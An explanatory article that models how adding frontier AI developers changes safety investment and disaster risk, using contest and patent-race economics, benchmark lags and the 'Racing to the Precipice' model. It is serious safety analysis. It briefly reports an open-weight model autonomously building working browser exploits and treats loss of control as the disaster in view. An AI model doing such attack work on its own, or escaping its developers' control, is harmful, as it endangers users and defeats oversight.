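# How the Number of Frontier AI Developers Affects Safety Investment

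## Competitors, entry and safety investment: the terms of the question

A small group of companies is competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and some governments are considering whether to join them. The leader could gain great wealth and influence. Many researchers fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and that developers in a hurry will do less to prevent one. The number of developers may therefore affect safety, regardless of who they are.

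If a fourth or fifth developer joins three leading ones, corner-cutting could increase or decrease. It could increase because each developer would have more rivals who could overtake it during a month of extra testing. It could decrease because each developer would have a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to spend heavily, and because a gamble that would have beaten two rivals may well fail against three or four. Both arguments are coherent, and formal models support each.

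### Race, prize, disaster and equilibrium

A race is a contest in which several developers work toward the same advance and the first, or the best, gains much more than the rest. The prize is that gain, which may be a market, a military advantage or a say in how the technology develops. A disaster is a harm so large that it falls on the competitors as well as on everyone else, for instance because developers lose control of a system. A developer's stake is what it loses if a disaster happens.

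Most of the theory relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be cautious or hasty. Each hasty developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time.

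If two developers are both cautious, each can expect 50. If only one hurries, it can expect 72 (80% of 90% of 100) and the other 18. The cautious one then does better to hurry too, which leaves each with 40. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to hurry, although both would prefer that neither did.

This result depends heavily on the 80%. If haste beats caution only 55% of the time, the hasty developer can expect 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it gets by staying cautious, and mutual caution becomes the equilibrium. A race's decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises a competitor's chance of winning. The result also depends on what the developers stand to lose. In the example, they lose only the prize in a disaster, but if each would also lose something worth more than 220, both would choose caution even at 80%.

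Recklessness, in these terms, is how much added disaster risk a developer accepts for a better chance of winning. Because it is hard to observe directly, much of the debate concerns safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff or time that a developer spends on lowering the chance that its systems cause a disaster. Some of this work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, for example, so developers have a competitive reason to supply one. The dispute is mainly about precautions that take time and do nothing for a developer's chance of winning.

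### Four quantities that can move apart

Claims about entry often conflate four quantities. Effort per competitor is what one developer spends on making its models more capable. Total effort is that spending summed across all developers. The safety share is safety investment as a fraction of a developer's total resources. The chance of disaster depends on the other three and on how safety work reduces danger, which spending figures alone do not show.

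The table gives invented figures for a race among three equal developers and for three versions of what might happen when a fourth arrives.

| Case | Resources, each | Safety share | Safety spending, each | Safety spending, total | Capability effort, each | Capability effort, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 100 | 20% | 20 | 60 | 80 | 240 |
| A fourth brings new money and all cut their safety share | 100 | 16% | 16 | 64 | 84 | 336 |
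| A fourth brings new money and all scale back | 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Four developers divide the original money and cut their safety share | 75 | 16% | 12 | 48 | 63 | 252 |

When the fourth developer brings new money and everyone trims the safety share, total safety spending rises from 60 to 64. Someone who counts safety researchers across the industry would report progress, even though each incumbent is spending less on safety and more on speed. More generally, if *n* equal developers each have resources *R* and safety share *s*, their total safety spending is *nRs*. After an equal entrant arrives with new money and the share changes to *s′*, the total is (*n* + 1)*Rs′*, which is higher than before whenever *s′*/*s* is greater than *n*/(*n* + 1). With three incumbents and an initial share of 20%, total safety spending rises as long as the new share is above 15%.

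The more optimistic observer has in mind the case in which everyone scales back. Each developer again spends 16 on safety, but its capability effort falls to 64 instead of rising to 84. Total capability effort still increases from 240 to 256, so the advance may come sooner even though no developer is working harder.

Whether entry makes the world safer depends on who benefits from safety work. In the case with new money and a falling share, suppose that each developer's safety work protects only its own system. If a system's chance of causing a disaster is 40% minus one percentage point for every unit its developer spends, entry raises that chance from 20% to 24%. Now suppose that budgets are the same but developers publish everything they learn about safety, so that total spending counts. If a system's chance of causing a disaster is 80% minus one percentage point for every unit that anyone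 spends, entry lowers it from 20% to 16%.

Those figures describe the risk of the whole race only if the winner's system alone can cause a disaster. If every system can, and the risks are independent, three systems at 20% give a 49% chance of at least one disaster, and four at 24% give 67%. Even if shared safety research lowers the risk to 16% per system, four systems give 50%, about the same as three at 20%. An extra developer can therefore add danger even if it doesn't make anyone more reckless.

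### Kinds of entry

An entrant is a developer added to an existing race, and the table shows why its source of funds matters. A company that moves profits from another business into AI adds resources, while a laboratory founded by a rival's former staff, with investors who would otherwise have backed that rival, mostly divides existing ones. If an entrant adds no resources, total safety spending rises only if the share spent on safety rises.

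Real entrants tend to both divide existing resources and add to them, because they need the same advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, and that 72% of global computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An entrant that buys chips this quarter probably takes them from another buyer, but over several years its orders may help pay for more production.

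Entrants also differ in how close they come to the lead. A developer at the frontier can win the prize and its rivals have to take it into account, while one that trails by a year gives the leaders little reason to change their plans. Amazon is a recent example of a developer somewhere between the two. It closed its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July 2026, then surprised observers on December 1 with Ergo, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), as Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand discussed in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). On private tasks drawn from its own businesses, Amazon (2026) measured Ergo at 65.4, against 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a public coding test in the same announcement, Ergo scored slightly above both.

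A trailing developer can still add to the chance of disaster. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues described, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. The experiment concerned one kind of software flaw, and its result was far less serious than a catastrophe, but it shows that a developer's chance of winning is not enough to judge the hazard it creates.

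Finally, more investment in AI and more competitors are different changes, though a single announcement may include both. An entrant may work independently or join with others. Two countries that each planned a program could run one together, which adds one competitor instead of two. A country could also put its money and computing power into an existing developer, which adds resources but no competitor. A merger between two leading developers reduces the number of competitors, and the merged developer may keep both safety teams or cut one as a duplicate.

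### How many frontier developers there are

A frontier developer is a company or state program whose best models are among the most capable in the world or at most a few months behind them. In late 2026, three American companies met any reasonable version of this definition. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results on coding, science, knowledge work and general reasoning into one score. In its November ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 points, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than its predecessor's 57, which puts it about a point ahead of Neon.

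Beyond those three, the count depends on what "a few months" means. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index built for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3, 2026 with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best open-weight score at 337, which Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model, with a score of 323, and was 177 days behind.

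A two-month cut-off therefore excludes Moonshot, a hundred-day cut-off includes it, and a half-year cut-off also includes Amazon, by less than a week. These lags also grow by a day each day until the next release. Kimi, for example, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lags also compare only public models. As Raschka noted, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gaps between developers' best internal systems could be quite different.

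The choice of test matters about as much as the choice of cut-off. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on October 23 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index that Artificial Analysis then used, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that gives most of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but the same Kimi model scored 46, which widened the gap between closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12.

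Private tests may be the better guide, since a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models?* also found a difference, estimating from 17 benchmarks a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag also varies by subject. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months on average in general capability. Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at more than half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, gave the scores behind that estimate, which were 160 for GLM 5.3 and 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may overstate the lag by December.

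Other measures put other companies near the top. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall index but scored below models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot on one test of office-style knowledge work (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its ranking for the week to November 22, Google models held the first three places, a Meta model was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news outlet IT之家. These votes measure users' preferences, which are probably a poor guide to which company is closest to a decisive technical advance.

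Membership of the frontier group also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google returned to the top three at the end of September, after more than seven months without releasing a closed model above its smaller Flash class. Such changes are awkward for a theory of races because most race models fix the number of competitors at the start, while real developers fall behind, return, or leave and come back under a new name.

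California's Senate Bill 53 draws the line differently, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, applied that threshold to published estimates and found that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell below it. A compute threshold is convenient for a regulator, but it is a weak indicator of who can win, because a developer may cross it and still trail the leaders by many months.

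For studying entry, a developer's lag behind the best models is the most useful measure, because it comes closest to measuring the developer's chance of catching up. By that measure, there were three clear frontier developers in early December 2026, and Moonshot was a borderline case. A newcomer that matched the leaders would be the fourth or fifth, depending on whether Moonshot is counted.

### Middle powers and sovereign programs

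A middle power is an economically advanced or influential state other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues use a related definition, which covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how others sell, use and regulate AI. Their sample includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as the European Union. A sovereign frontier program is a state-funded effort by one or more countries to build frontier models under their own authority. Its budget and partners would largely determine whether it became a full competitor, a trailing one, or a new source of money for an existing developer.

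## How the number of rivals changes research effort

Economists had studied races and contests for decades before anyone applied the theory to AI. Their models do not include disasters, so they cannot be used to judge how dangerous a race is, but they describe how hard each competitor works for the prize and how that effort changes when another competitor enters. An extra rival can raise or lower effort, depending partly on when competitors pay for their research.

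### Equal rivals and a fixed prize

The simplest model is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Contestants make bids they cannot recover, and each one's chance of winning is its share of all bids (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, 2020). In this model, a developer that accounts for a quarter of all research spending has a one-in-four chance of winning.

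Suppose one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y* competing for a prize worth *V*. The rival's expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Another unit of spending raises its expected prize by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it spends until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. In equilibrium, *n* equal rivals each spend *x*, so *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Substituting these gives spending of (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² each and (*n* − 1)*V*/*n* in total. For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

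| Rivals | Spending, each | Spending, total | Expected profit, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A lone contestant would win by spending almost nothing. When a second arrives, each spends 25, and every later arrival lowers spending per contestant. If a third joined and all three spent 25, one more unit would raise a contestant's expected prize by only 0.89, less than the unit spent, so each would cut back to 22.2. Total spending still rises, because the newcomer adds more than the others cut. When a fourth arrives, for example, the other three cut about 10 between them and the newcomer spends almost 19.

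The last column shows who would want to enter. If taking part costs a fixed 5, a fourth rival expects to gain 1.25 and enters, while a fifth expects to lose 1 and stays out. A government that wants a frontier program for reasons other than profit might enter anyway.

The decisiveness of spending changes the amounts in the table but not the pattern. If each rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power *m*, equilibrium spending is *m* times the amounts shown, as long as *m* is low enough that no rival expects a loss. When *m* is one half, a lead in spending raises the chance of winning by less, and five rivals spend 8 each instead of 16.

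In laboratory contests, people spend more than the formula predicts. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) reports experiments with groups of different sizes. Models that allow for mistakes fitted the results well, and the estimated mistakes were larger in larger groups. Players in small groups were also more likely to adjust their spending in a direction that raised their earnings. The formula is therefore least reliable for predicting how much people spend when there are many contestants.

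### Two patent races with opposite answers

Tullock's contest does not include timing. In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize and the others get nothing, so spending also affects how soon the race ends. In the two best-known patent-race models, entry has opposite effects on each firm's research effort.

Loury (1979) assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. In his model, each firm invests less as rivals join, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980) kept almost all of Loury's model but assumed that each firm keeps paying until one of them succeeds. With that change, each firm invests more as rivals join.

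Both models give a firm that spends *x* a success rate *h*, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. Let *a* be the combined success rate of its rivals, and *r* the discount rate at which future money loses value. If the prize is worth *V* when someone wins it, a firm's expected profit is

- *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x* when it pays up front, and
- (*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*) when it pays a flow of *x* per year. Lee and Wilde also allow a fixed cost of entry, which does not affect the choice of *x*.

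We can see why the answers differ by working out what a firm gains from spending one more unit. The unit raises the firm's success rate by a small amount, *h′*. Success brings in *V*, but it also takes the firm out of the race, so the firm gives up *W*, the value of still being in it. *W* is the prize the firm could expect minus its remaining research costs. The extra unit therefore earns *h′*(*V* − *W*) for each year the race continues. The race lasts an average of *D* = 1/(*a* + *h* + *r*) years after discounting, so the total gain is *h′*(*V* − *W*)*D*.

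If the firm pays up front, it compares that gain with a cost of 1. A new rival lowers *W*, because a place in a more crowded race is worth less, and this makes winning soon more valuable. It also shortens the race, so the extra research has less time to produce a win, while its cost stays the same. Among equal firms, the effect of the shorter race is larger, so each firm spends less.

If the firm pays as it goes, an extra unit of annual spending costs 1 for each year of the race, or *D* in total. A shorter race now reduces the gain and the cost in the same proportion, so *D* cancels out. The new rival's only remaining effect is to lower *W*, which makes success more attractive compared with staying in the race, so each firm spends more.

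An invented example shows the size of these effects. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a firm's annual success rate is 0.1 times the square root of its spending.

| Firms | Up-front cost: spending, each | Up-front cost: average months to discovery | Flow cost: annual spending, each | Flow cost: average months to discovery | Flow cost: average total bill, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
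| 2 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 8.9 |

Suppose a third firm joins two others and no firm changes its spending. With up-front costs, *V* − *W* rises by 24% but the race becomes 30% shorter, so a further unit of research returns 0.86. With flow costs, *V* − *W* rises by 12% and nothing offsets the increase, so a further unit returns 1.12.

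In Lee and Wilde's model, firms work more intensely as rivals join, but in this example each firm spends less over the whole race because the race ends much sooner (last column of the table). For an AI developer, that would mean a higher monthly research budget but far fewer months for anything else, including safety work that needs time more than money.

Loury's result also depends on the firms being equal. If a firm's own success rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate plus the discount rate, it invests more when its rivals get stronger, even if it must pay for research up front. A dominant developer with a few weak challengers might meet this condition, but one of three close competitors would not.

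In both models, competition wastes research effort. For any given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, because part of its gain from speed comes from lowering the others' chances of winning. This part, called business stealing, adds nothing to the firms' combined gain. If research also becomes more productive with scale at first, free entry brings in too many firms.

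Even total research effort need not rise with the number of firms. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz model a market where firms compete on price and each can run several projects aimed at the same innovation. In this model, the total number of projects and the effort put into them do not depend on the number of firms. Under those conditions, a new AI laboratory would displace projects that existing ones would have run.

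### Which cost applies to computing power

A frontier developer has both kinds of cost. It commits money to chips and data centers before it knows who will win, as in Loury's model, and then decides month by month how to use them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the second decision. In its model, installed computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and the developer chooses the share that goes to capability research. The cost of research is then mostly the revenue that the same chips would have earned from customers. This is much closer to the cost in Lee and Wilde's model, because it stops when the developer moves the chips back to customers.

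A new competitor could therefore lead a company to order fewer chips for 2028 but devote more of its existing chips to research. The second effect probably matters more for safety, at least in the short run, because safety research also needs those chips.

This division may be too neat. A data center keeps much of its value after its owner loses the race, since the owner can use it to serve customers or rent it out, so its cost is only partly sunk. More seriously, flow costs encourage effort only if they end when a rival wins. So far, AI developers have kept spending after rivals pulled ahead. Google, for example, dropped out of the top three and later returned. Spending that continues whoever wins works like an up-front commitment. The case for Lee and Wilde is therefore stronger if developers expect a decisive advance to end the contest than if they expect releases to continue indefinitely.

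Both models also have firms choose their spending only once. Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing of Innovation*, reviewed them alongside a more general model in which firms vary their investment over time, and argued that a reasonable model must let firms adjust as they learn whether anyone has succeeded. Once firms can adjust, it matters who is ahead.

### Laggards who give up, and sponsors who limit entry

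In 1985, Harris and Vickers studied races in which a firm wins once its accumulated research passes a known threshold. According to Gilbert's 2006 survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, firms in such a race compete hard while they are close together. If one falls far enough behind, the leader can guarantee victory, so the follower has no reason to keep spending. The leader can then proceed as if it had no rivals, and new entrants that start far behind do not change its pace.

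This result holds only when it is nearly certain what will win the race. If luck plays a part, a firm that is behind still has a chance and may keep competing. In the models of uncertain races that Gilbert reviews, including later work by Harris and Vickers, the leader usually still invests more than the followers. Doraszelski found exceptions in 2003 with a model in which accumulated knowledge raises a firm's chance of success. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then spend less, and a follower may outspend it to catch up. Whether followers choose safe or risky research is a separate question from how much they spend.

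*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly paired subjects in a patent race and varied their starting positions and distance from the target. Average effort was highest when the two players were tied. If the same holds for AI, a new developer's effect on research effort depends mainly on how close it is to the leaders. A developer that caught up with the three current leaders would give each of them another close rival, while one that stayed a year behind might not change their effort.

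Economists have usually recommended that contest organizers admit few competitors. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that the ideal number is two in some models, including one by Fullerton and McAfee (1999). A single contestant has nobody to beat, but with more than two, each has a lower chance of winning and so less reason to work, and the organizer has more entries to pay for and judge.

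Tullock's contest helps show what this advice depends on. Effort per contestant is highest with two rivals, at 25 each, but total effort rises with the number of rivals, from 50 with two to 80 with five and 90 with ten. An organizer who will use only one solution may prefer two serious attempts to five lighter ones. For someone worried about a reckless race, the same reasoning favors more competitors, because each then has less incentive to hurry. However, the argument transfers poorly to AI, where no organizer fixes the prize and decides who may compete.

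### When rivals change the prize

A new competitor can also change the value of winning, which the models so far hold fixed. Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not. A monopolist whose new product replaces its old one gains only the increase over its existing profit, while a firm with little profit to lose gains almost all of the new product's profit. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that firms in competitive markets therefore have a stronger incentive than a monopolist to improve their production methods, provided that the inventor can keep others from copying.

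When rivals can copy an innovation, having more of them usually reduces research effort, because each additional firm that uses the innovation leaves the inventor with a smaller share of the market. Frontier AI is partly protected from copying. Leading developers keep their methods and trained models private, but by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December 2026. A three-month lead is worth much more if it lets the leader stay ahead permanently than if customers switch to a cheaper model once it catches up.

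In a 2005 paper, Aghion and four co-authors combined these opposing forces and found that the relationship between competition and innovation follows an inverted U. When competition is weak, increasing it raises innovation, because closely matched firms invest to escape their rivals. Beyond some point, more competition lowers innovation, because laggards see too little profit in catching up. Intense competition also leaves fewer industries with closely matched firms, and those are the industries where competition encourages research.

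The inverted-U curve does not show whether three frontier developers are to the left or the right of the peak. Competition in this literature means pressure on profits in the product market, which two firms can create by cutting prices and ten can avoid by selling different things. The inverted U is also not a general result. In a standard model with two firms, investment can follow a U shape instead, first falling and then rising as their products become more alike, and laboratory tests weakly supported that pattern. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) models research as a series of steps that reveal whether an idea is good, and finds that more competition generally increases the time firms devote to research.

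Another problem with data on real industries is that research costs help determine how many firms there are. Gilbert points out that when entry requires a very large investment, only a few firms can recover it. If an industry has three firms that all spend heavily, it may have so few because research is expensive. Comparing it with less concentrated industries would then reveal little about what effect a fourth would have. Frontier AI may well be such an industry.

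### Evidence on effort

Testing the theory requires data on individual projects, because the models describe firms with a single project. Most published figures cover whole companies with many projects. Cockburn and Henderson warned in *Racing To Invest?* that firm-level data cannot be used to test such models without "some heroic assumptions", so they collected spending and results for individual research programs at ten drug companies over more than 17 years. An AI developer's total research budget has the same weakness, because it combines spending on the race for the most capable model with spending on products, efficiency and safety.

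Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by creating the race. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, had subjects invest in research with uncertain results and varied the number of competitors. Larger groups invested more in total but less per person, as in Tullock's contest and Loury's race, and typical behavior was close to the Nash equilibrium. Such an experiment mainly confirms that people respond to the incentives they face, and it cannot show which incentives an AI developer faces.

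Software contests offer larger samples and real stakes. Boudreau and colleagues studied TopCoder, a company whose regular contests gave programmers 75 minutes to solve three problems. The company divided entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 and awarded prizes by rank within each room. Some people who registered never appeared, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors for reasons unrelated to the problem. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations.

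Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.63 points, after adjusting for the competitors' skill. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 23 points, or 8% of the mean score of 283. Tullock's formula predicts a 24% fall in spending over the same range, though scores and spending are not directly comparable. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so effort here means concentration. The researchers inferred it from the scores rather than observing it, but a crowded room might also lower scores by making people nervous.

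The best score in the room fell by 0.88 points per added competitor, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, because each newcomer also brought another chance of an excellent solution. The effects also depended on the type of problem. For problems from one familiar category, an extra competitor reduced the average score by 8.07 points and the best score by 5.46. For problems that combined several categories, and so had no standard method, the average fell by only 2.32 points and the best score rose by 2.19.

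That last figure is probably the most relevant to AI, because the most capable model comes from whichever developer does best and there is no standard method for building the next one. An extra competitor could therefore advance the frontier even if every developer put in slightly less effort. But the evidence comes from rooms of 15 to 20 people, and a change from three competitors to four is far outside that range.

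Strong and weak competitors also respond differently to added rivals, which averages can hide. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examined 2,775 individuals in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes and random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. In the theory they tested, the weakest have almost no chance of winning however many enter, so they barely react. Those in the middle face many close rivals and give up some effort. The strongest expect a large gain from winning, so it can be worthwhile for them to work harder to stay ahead of a larger field. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reached a similar conclusion in theory, correcting an earlier argument that every contestant reduces effort when more enter.

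It is unclear where a frontier developer fits in this picture. Compared with everyone who builds AI models, the three leaders are the most skilled contestants, and a larger field behind them could make them work harder. Compared with one another, they look more like the middle group, in which a new equal discourages effort. Adding several trailing programs could therefore have the opposite effect from adding one equal. Under the Harris and Vickers model, the leaders would not react to the trailing programs at all.

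*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, by List, van Soest and colleagues, shows that effort can rise or fall with the number of contestants, depending on how common good luck is. If good luck is common, a large contest is likely to have several contestants near the top, where a little more effort can decide the result, so effort rises as contestants are added. If good luck is rare, the winner of a large contest probably had a stroke of luck that others could not have matched by working harder, so effort falls. The theory closely matched the results of their laboratory and field tests. For AI, the effect of adding developers therefore depends partly on whether progress comes mainly from steady improvements that any well-funded developer can make or from rare insights.

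None of these studies measures safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) contrast their model with the older race models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Harris and Vickers, in which research creates no shared risk of disaster. More research effort also does not necessarily mean less safety investment. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so the computing power for extra capability research can come from either of the other two uses. A developer that responds to a new rival by shifting computing power from customers to capability research can speed up without reducing its safety research, while one that scales back its capability research may cut its safety team at the same time.

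The TopCoder contests recorded one measure of quality, the proportion of correct programs, which fell by about 0.4 percentage points with each added competitor. A program that failed its tests earned nothing, so the programmers bore all the consequences of their own mistakes. But a developer that skips a safety test would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and could therefore respond quite differently to a new rival.

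## The first AI race model: more teams under three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how much safety to give up, rather than how much to spend as in the patent-race models. The short paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and has since been the starting point for several larger models. Its best-known result, that extra teams make a race more dangerous, holds only in some versions of the model, depending on what the teams know about one another.

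### Capability, safety and enmity

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

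Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the score of a fully safe team of the highest capability by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 5, dropping them closes only a fifth of the gap.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers another's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

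Companies can have high enmity without being hostile to each other. Two companies that want only a winner-take-all prize, and would lose nothing else in a disaster, have an enmity of 1. Enmity falls as they have more to lose in a disaster. If the prize is worth 100 and each company would also lose something worth 220 in a disaster, enmity is 100/320, or about 0.31.

### When no team knows any capability

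In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because the teams all have the same information, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, because its victory now carries an extra disaster risk of *ε*. That happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

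*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four, and 80% with five.

For a given level of safety, the gain from skipping precautions, *εes*/*μ*, is the same however many teams are racing. The expected downside shrinks as teams are added, because a team with, say, a one-in-five chance of winning is seldom the one whose missing precautions matter. It therefore has less reason to take them.

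Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but their formula has an exception. When capability matters enough, all teams choose complete safety, and adding another does not change the risk. For example, with *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk stays at zero until an eleventh team joins.

### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the two most capable teams matter. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety, but if it cut too much, winning would be worth less to it than letting the leader win.

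Let *Δ* be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s* if the leader wins with safety *s*, so it will not reduce its own safety below (1 − *e*)*s* to win. The leader can therefore raise its safety until its score just matches that of a runner-up at this minimum. At that point the difference between their safety levels, *es*, equals *Δ*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least *e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, obtained the same pair of strategies as a limiting case of a more general model with two states.

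More teams make this race riskier because they narrow the average gap between the best two, which is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

These are averages over many possible races. In any particular race, an entrant that ranks third or lower has no effect on safety. One just behind or just ahead of the leader makes the race much more dangerous, while one far ahead of everyone makes it safer.

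### When each team knows only its own capability

The number of teams has its most complicated effect when capabilities are private. A team with capability *x* now wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which happens with probability (*x*/*μ*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Balancing the gain from a small cut in safety against the added risk, as before, gives

*s* = *x*/*T*, where *T* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1).

Teams with capability of at least the threshold *T* choose complete safety, and weaker teams take risks. A weak team will probably lose whatever it does, so it gives up little by taking a risk that matters only if it wins. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

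When *μ* is below the threshold *T*, every team gambles and the overall risk is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*T*). Otherwise, the risk is *T*<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>). With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With *μ* at 5, the same change lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%. The risk is the same for two teams and five, at about 5%, when *μ* is about 3.8.

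Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal in a footnote. Only teams with low capability take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to have low capability. We can separate the steps with the formula. The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5.

| Teams | Chance that a given team gambles | Chance that the winner gambled | Average disaster risk if it did | Overall risk |
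|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 9.0% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.4% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 20% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 60% | 7.8% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 70% | 11.8% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 17% |

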